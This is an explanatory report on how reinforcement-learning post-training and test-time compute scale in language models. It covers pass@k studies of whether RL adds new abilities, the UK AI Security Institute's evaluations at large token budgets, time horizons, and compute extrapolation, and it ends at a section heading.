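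Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted power laws to the error rates of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. Ten times the compute cut the error rate by about 14% for the base model with 14 billion parameters, but by less than 2% for the one with 0.5 billion. When the total number of training steps was fixed, training on the same problems up to 25 times did almost no harm, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A shortage of good problems may therefore limit developers less than the number of unique problems suggests.

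### Weaker than the laws for pretraining

A pretraining law covers models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data, so a developer can use it to predict how a new model will perform before training it. ScaleRL's formula predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, and researchers must refit it for each model and set of problems. *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that such curves are mainly useful for choosing between training recipes. It notes that Khatri and colleagues give no guidance on which data or base model to use, and that harder problems might change the results.

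Most reinforcement-learning forecasts also extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit them, compared with 300 times for Marin's pretraining forecast.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, which makes a plateau hard to interpret. A model that levels off at 61% on one set of mathematics problems might keep improving on easier problems or with a better training recipe. Some researchers avoid the limit by using ratings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average reward per episode rises unevenly with compute, but that an Elo rating, which is used to rank chess players and has no maximum, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This relationship allowed reliable predictions at up to a hundred times the compute used for the fit. Language model developers mostly report success rates, so it isn't clear whether the approach would work as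 well for them.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems from the same collection as the training problems. In their runs with small batches, scores on these problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. Tan and colleagues saw steady gains on unfamiliar mathematics tests but only marginal gains in coding and science, and their largest model got worse at logic puzzles. Even a perfect extrapolation of the training curve could therefore give a wrong forecast of performance on other kinds of tasks.

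### Dividing compute between attempts and updates

Even for a fixed model and set of problems, total compute doesn't determine the result. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide it. They measured compute by the number of answers the model writes during training:

answers = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

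With little compute, making few attempts at each problem and updating the model often worked best. As compute grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. Making 2,048 attempts was no better than making 512, and the best number levelled off sooner for hard problems. Within a moderate range, the number of problems in each update made little difference.

Extra attempts at each problem mainly make the model more consistent on easy problems, while on hard ones they make it more likely that the group of attempts contains at least one correct answer to learn from. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, increasing the group from 16 attempts to 512 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from about 15% to more than 99%.

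Khatri and colleagues had found that changing the number of attempts between 8 and 32 barely affected their curves. They kept the total batch size fixed and tried a much narrower range, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Two laboratories could report the same reinforcement learning compute and get different results from it, which makes forecasting harder.

### The cost of training for longer reasoning

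The curves so far keep the problems fixed and ask how the score rises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, fixed the score at 90% and asked how much training a model needs as problems require more steps of reasoning. They generated logic problems in which the model receives a list of facts and rules and has to find which of four statements follows from them. The depth D is the number of inferences, one after another, that the proof requires. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the number of training steps T followed a power law:

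T ∝ D^γ

With only "if-then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice as many training steps. With "and", "not", "or" and "for all" added, γ rose to 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as many. At that rate, problems ten times as deep would need about 400 times as many steps. This is a steep increase, but much slower than exponential growth, which fitted the data less well. The FLOP required may rise faster than the number of steps if deeper problems also need longer answers.

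The exponent γ depended heavily on the depth and order of the training problems. In the version with "if-then" and "and" rules, γ was 2.36 when the model trained only on problems of the target depth, 1.70 when it trained on a mixture of depths, and 1.33 when the problems gradually became deeper. A forecaster therefore can't treat the exponent as a constant if developers change how they train.

Training on richer logic also transferred better to other subjects. The model's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the most complex problems, but only to about 52% after training on the simplest. But the models could reason only somewhat beyond the depth of the problems they had trained on. At about three times that depth, even models trained on the deepest problems did little better than guessing.

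## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning, but its base model may already have been able to solve many of those problems occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes occasional successes reliable, a forecaster could estimate the limit of this training in advance by sampling the base model many times. But if it adds skills the base model lacked, no measurement of the base model, including its loss, sets a limit on what the finished model can do.

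Researchers have mostly used pass@k with a large k to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. If a trained model solves problems that its base model misses in hundreds of attempts, it has probably gained a new ability. The performance ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted can't show this because they describe single attempts.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to the AIME. Tests on programming and on problems with images started from models that had already had some fine-tuning. Most tests allowed between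 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

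| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the trained model scored 18 points higher than the base model with one attempt and 5 points lower with 256. But most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when the 256-attempt score had hardly changed. Five other training algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 attempts, about the same as the base model. So the evidence that this training doesn't expand the set of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it always shrinks it.

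An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets, and the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts per problem.

Something like this seems to have happened on the 2024 AIME. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others.

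Distillation, by contrast, helped at every number of attempts when DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly, using the same model and data set for both. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%. Any limit the base model sets on reinforcement learning therefore doesn't apply to all post-training.

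### Lucky guesses and short token budgets

Lucky guesses inflated coverage in the tests by Brown and colleagues, and they could also inflate base models' scores here. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Trained models scored higher than base models on that measure at every number of attempts.

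Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where luck matters much less. Guessing probably accounts for some, but not all, of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

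The token budget can also distort the comparison, this time in favour of the trained model. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared each of 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning model it started from, and divided the change in single-attempt scores into three parts: finishing more often before the budget ran out, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts.

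With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing more answers within the budget. Given more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without extra training. When the starting models already had enough tokens, the trained models gained mainly by answering correctly more often. Problems that only the trained models solved, minus those that only the starting models solved, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% held up after resampling or a close reading.

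### Problems with no correct attempt

Since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, reinforcement learning tends to stay within what the model can already do. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. The model learned all ten types of problem that it had previously solved more than 10% of the time, but only six of the 32 types that it had solved less than 0.5% of the time. Neither longer training nor a different reward changed this limit.

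*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if training rewards only final answers, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. The proof doesn't establish how many real problems are that hard, and six types out of 32 is well above zero. Still, developers who want to go far beyond the base model probably need some other way to get the first correct solutions.

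### Longer training

Many of these runs were short, so more training might have produced new skills. ProRL, a 2025 project from Nvidia, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. To keep the model trying different approaches, the researchers skipped problems where every attempt had the same result and used a drift penalty like DeepSeek's. They reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, mainly in subjects where the starting model is weak.

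Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, retested the released models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. Of about 3,400 problems, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the new successes (39 of the 48) were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers had suggested.

Results varied greatly by puzzle type. On one set of graph-colouring problems, training raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, training raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other types, including one about finding patterns in a row of cells, the first version of ProRL still scored higher than the starting model at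 the largest number of attempts.

ProRL is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems it previously could not, but there were few such problems, and longer training did not prevent losses on others. The starting model had also already learned from a stronger model's reasoning through distillation.

The losses may come partly from current algorithms. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changed the training updates to favour solutions that still work when the parameters shift slightly. This improved scores at 256 attempts without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

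### A curriculum with a little help from a teacher

The largest reported expansion comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. At the start of each round, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They chose 20 to 43 of these problems, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit the model's new level.

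Cai and colleagues then tested the models on two years of the AIME and 500 other competition problems. Across the five models, they counted 538 cases where the starting model failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these with the same number of attempts. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5.

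This effect is much bigger than ProRL's, but there are several reasons to discount it. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the study doesn't compare the full method with fine-tuning on those solutions alone. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it, so the starting models would probably have solved some of the 538 problems with another 256 attempts. The count is also doubtful, because Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved problems for one model, while that model's published benchmark scores imply about 53.

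Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, although the R1 team's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had scored 28.9%. Perhaps the larger model ran out of tokens before answering. If so, part of the improvement may be what Yang calls finishing.

Even so, the idea is sound, because a few correct examples can give reinforcement learning something to reward. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions to hard problems before reinforcement learning starts.

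### Varying both stages in chess

Most studies start from a model that someone else pretrained, so they can't show how the amount of pretraining affects the outcome. Shen and colleagues could vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning because chess models need so little compute. Their models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model only if it got every move of a puzzle right.

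Starting reinforcement learning too early gave limited gains. With a small total budget, the extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for the weaker starting model. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula that gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. There was no single amount of pretraining at which reinforcement learning began to work.

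Pretraining had a more lasting benefit than reinforcement learning when the models could make several attempts. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed or slightly lowered the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often helped more. This agrees with the pattern Yue and colleagues found, although they used far more than 16 attempts.

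In chess, researchers can also calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. These changes help explain how single-attempt scores can rise while scores over many attempts stay flat.

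Shen and colleagues describe these rare moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning. But a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 98% of sets of 100 attempts, so ordinary repeated sampling might have found many of the newly favoured moves.

### A skill with a one-in-a-million chance

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so in principle it could write any correct solution by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore argue for measuring which solutions a model produces within a realistic number of attempts, rather than every solution it could possibly write.

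Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a type of problem. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1%, and a 50% chance would take almost 700,000 attempts. If training raised the success rate to 50%, nearly any experiment would record a new ability. It would make no difference to someone using the model, or to a forecaster who had tested the base model a thousand times, whether training had added the skill or made an existing one more reliable.

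If a model solved a kind of problem only once in a million attempts, that would matter a lot to the developer, because reinforcement learning would rarely have a success to learn from. With groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer. If one in a thousand of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million training answers had been attempts at this kind of problem, the run would have had about a 0.5% chance of producing even one correct answer.

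But a model can have a tiny chance of success without lacking any particular skill. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it has about a one in a million chance of getting the whole solution right. Raising the reliability of each step to 97% makes the chance 54%. A developer could raise it by training first on problems that need only five of the steps. The model would solve these about 3% of the time, so around 40% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

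Yang found some evidence that the starting model can often already produce the steps it needs. In 26 physics cases, readers identified the step that distinguished the trained model's right answer from the starting model's wrong one. Each step also appeared in other attempts by the starting model. In 17 cases, the starting model included the step in its wrong answers but did not follow it through.

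In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues for this reason that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning adds or amplifies skills without first examining the base model. If the base model already produces complete solutions in a practical number of attempts, training can amplify them. If it can do each step but rarely puts the steps together, it needs practice at combining them. If it can't do one of the steps, it must first acquire that skill, for example from new data or a teacher. Qu has tested this scheme only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it fits the other results well. Amplifying and adding skills differ mostly in how hard the first success is to get, and the distinction is sharp only when the model lacks a necessary step.

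### Whether the results apply to frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Frontier systems have since proved open theorems, which shows that they can find solutions no person had written down, but not which stage of development made this possible. A new proof can be built from familiar steps, and these systems can also use very large amounts of test-time compute. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, a laboratory would have to run its base model on the same theorems, perhaps millions of times.

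Models of any size should need a first success before reinforcement learning can build on it, but the measured limits, such as Yang's 2.1 points, probably won't carry over. A stronger base model will occasionally solve much harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. Laboratories also use far more compute, can add harder problems as a model improves, and can train one model on another's solutions. Proof checkers also remove most of the problem of lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base, and suggested that training over many turns with feedback might do so.

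Forecasters can use a base model's success rate over many attempts as a reasonable guide to which problems reinforcement learning can soon train it to solve reliably. The rate is a much weaker guide to which problems a laboratory could get it to solve through a long series of training runs. Forecasters can't identify either set of problems from pretraining loss alone.

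## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger token budgets

Evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of tokens, turns or minutes and count anything it hasn't solved by then as a failure. A low score can therefore mean that the model can't do the task or that it ran out of budget. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried to distinguish the two.

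AISI's main study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. No benchmark covered all 12 models. The researchers tested six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, they reused earlier AISI results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

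### How the models could use more tokens

Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple scaffold. Token budgets included both the tokens a model read and those it wrote. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so a run of 10 million tokens contains far fewer than 10 million tokens of new text.

Once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns, so it could continue beyond its context window (the most text it can read at once). It could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, it received a standard message inviting it to refine the answer or try a different approach. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

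Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of the runs, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it told the model whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct answer.

Models often left much of the budget unused. Without feedback, 94% of runs on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, about a third of runs reached the limit. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model settled on an answer early, and a different scaffold might have produced better results with the same budget.

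### Building a capability curve

For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is then:

S(t) = runs solved within t tokens / all runs

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It solves the task after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens in three runs, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report only the 20%. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed that evaluators publish curves of score against token budget instead of single scores.

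This method gets a score for every smaller budget from one set of long runs. In a note on capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that these scores match those from a real test at the smaller budget only if the agent doesn't plan around its limit. An agent told it has 1 million tokens might use them better than it uses the first million of a longer run. If so, the curve would exaggerate the gain from a larger budget.

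The scoring rule is also generous, because a run counts as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the model gets no feedback, the curve is therefore closer to the coverage Brown and colleagues measured in repeated sampling than to the performance a user would get. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

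Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when it wasn't. Models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short answers. People with a new expert question rarely have an answer key, so the 9-point gain is the better guide to ordinary use.

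### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each curve's height at the benchmark's usual budget with its height at their own limit. Where published tests limited time or turns, the researchers estimated a range of equivalent token budgets and used the top of it. The table gives the average gain across the six models and, in the last column, that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

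| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

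The two large gains are uncertain, with error ranges of plus or minus 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 points for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so its gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 extra problems per model. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the problems. Humanity's Last Exam had 100 questions, but its gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

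The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible mainly because the token budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off, and every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits the HealthBench results, where models had no tools and no reliable way to tell whether a new answer was better. But models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and their scores rose even without feedback. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which gives credit if any submission is correct, and part may come from questions whose answers a model can check by reasoning.

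AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This seems to conflict with the software results in the table, mostly because the two comparisons start from different budgets. Usual budgets run from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The table starts from the top of those ranges, where models have already made most of the gain, while the July figure starts near the bottom. AISI doesn't say whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. The models averaged about 66% at the study's limits, so they would have scored roughly 41% at 1 million tokens on the first reading and 53% on the second.

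For TerminalBench, the table probably understates the gain over an ordinary test. The 7.3 million figure matches the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so the official rules stop most tasks much sooner. Forecasters often can't tell how much a limit lowered a published score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

### Why newer models gain more

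Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold that excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it writes to solve them. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty.

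| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Extra tokens help only if the model can eventually solve the task. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. Newer models can make use of more tokens. The tasks they newly solve also tend to be hard ones that take many tokens, so the successes appear at larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity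 tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Better efficiency, by contrast, moves successes to smaller budgets, where an ordinary test would already count them.

Newer models' curves were clearly steeper on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, but barely steeper on the other three benchmarks. In a separate data set, Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful token budget grew over time, while the gain per token showed no consistent trend. These results are compatible if newer models mainly keep making progress for longer. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

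The ranking of models can also change as the budget grows. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of agents on scientific tasks, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%, at roughly twice the cost per task.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can give the whole budget to one run or divide it among several independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

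| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Dividing the token budget among several runs helped a lot on questions that a model can answer in a single response. On tasks that require work with files and programs, it helped only at budgets near the limit, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models gained least. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

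The HealthBench result is the least trustworthy. A language model graded the answers on a scale with a maximum score of 1. In a sample where two stronger graders agreed, its grades were off by more than 0.2 on about a third of answers, and were too high as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But when only one of ten runs has to pass, a single grade that is too high can be enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a similar check, so that gain is much more trustworthy.

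Separate runs may become more useful again at very large budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where a solution can nearly always be improved. They ranked the best solutions at each budget with Elo ratings, as in chess.

Independent attempts provide an exact baseline for these ratings. As in Jones's simple model of Hex, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the attempts, so n attempts against m have odds of n to m. The rating difference is:

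400 log10(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. Several agents at first gained more than that from each tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. When Liu and colleagues combined all the problems, every agent's gain per tenfold increase had fallen below 400 points by the largest budgets, possibly because agents commit to an approach early and then only refine it. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the best human entrants instead gained more from each doubling of time as the contest went on.

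On one packing puzzle, the model Kimi K2.7 fell below the baseline after 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then split 100 million tokens across different numbers of sessions, and three worked best. Based on the ratings, three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time. The researchers present three as their formula's prediction, but the formula rounds 100/38 down to two. Even so, a moderate split beat both extremes on this puzzle and on a set of machine-learning problems.

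### Time horizons at different budgets

A score in percentage points is hard to compare across benchmarks, so AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete. For each task, evaluators estimate how long a skilled person would take. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate p. In the version that METR (2026) uses, it is:

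horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 8 × 1/4, or 2 hours. AISI uses the 80% horizon with a similar fit, and counts a run as failed if it needed more tokens than the budget.

On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

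So the horizon grew 7-fold when the token budget grew 20-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is log 7/log 20, or 0.65, and each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.9 times the tokens. The budget per hour of human work also rises, from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. In Redwood Research's terms, a factor of 7 in the 20-fold increase is due to larger tasks, and the remaining factor of 2.9 is extra compute for the same amount of work. This division is rough because many runs use less than their full budget.

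AISI also examined the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose as a power of the time a human needs for the task, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 and a lot of scatter. A task twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed budget. For example, no model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours.

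If tokens were the only obstacle, this relationship means that a 20 times larger budget would extend the horizon at least 20-fold. The measured rise was smaller, which suggests that long tasks are also harder in ways that extra tokens don't fix, although the test may have too few long tasks to show a larger one. AISI's illustration fits the exponent poorly. In it, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is about 1,000 times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long, which implies an exponent near 1.7. The exponent is provisional, since AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming.

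Progress also appears faster at larger token budgets. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...* gives doubling times, read from AISI's chart, of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because extra tokens help the newest models most. A forecaster who applied the low-budget trend to well-funded users would therefore underestimate the horizons available to them, by a growing margin.

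The direction of this result is more certain than the 14-hour figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) listed the longest task in the set as 12 hours, so 14 is an extrapolation. Only six tasks were 8 hours or longer, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also said that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the time a task takes a person is only a loose guide to whether a small token budget will stop a model from finishing it. METR has a similar problem with its software tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

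AISI reasonably keeps the 2.5 million token cap so that it can compare models over time, but the larger budget is closer to what a determined user would choose. In AISI's March tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60, far less than an expert earns in a day.

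## Test-time compute beyond the levels used in training

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought under a token limit. By the end of its reinforcement learning, R1-Zero could write at most 65,536 tokens per answer. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per task. With a budget larger than its training limit, a model might stop improving at that limit or keep improving well past it. Tillman (2026) calls the second case compute extrapolation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If this is common, a model's maximum capability may depend on budgets that neither its developer nor an evaluator has tried.

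### Measuring compute extrapolation

The definition covers ways of using compute that a model learns in training, such as writing a longer chain of thought or working in a larger team of agents. It is less relevant to methods that users add, such as majority voting.

Tillman sets the training limit, N, so that tasks on which the model used at most N compute account for 99% of the training compute. If the limit were the most compute used on any training task, a single enormous task would raise it, even though the model could hardly have learned much from that task. A method shows compute extrapolation if performance keeps rising when the model uses more than N on a task.

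Tillman describes the extrapolation with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If f is a curve fitted to performance up to N, and the model scores S with a larger amount of compute C, the slope is:

p = (S − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N))

A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing.

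In an invented example, a developer trains a model on chains of thought of at most 100,000 tokens. The model's score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, reaching 50% at 100,000. The table shows two ways the curve could continue beyond that length, using tokens as a stand-in for FLOP.

| Tokens per task | Earlier trend | Score without extrapolation | Score with extrapolation | Slope with extrapolation |
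|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | |
| 1 million | 60% | 50% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 10 million | 70% | 50% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 80% | 50% | 62% | 0.4 |

If the model with extrapolation stops improving at 10 million tokens, its ceiling is 100 times N. Tillman believes that in many cases the ceiling will be between 1,000 and a million times N, or that there won't be one.

The 99% rule only partly solves the problem of outliers. Suppose training includes a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each and one attempt of a billion tokens. The long attempt uses just under 1% of the tokens, so N stays at 100,000. Ten such attempts would use about 9%, which would raise N to a billion, even though a model probably couldn't learn much from ten attempts either.

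### From o1 and R1 to newer models

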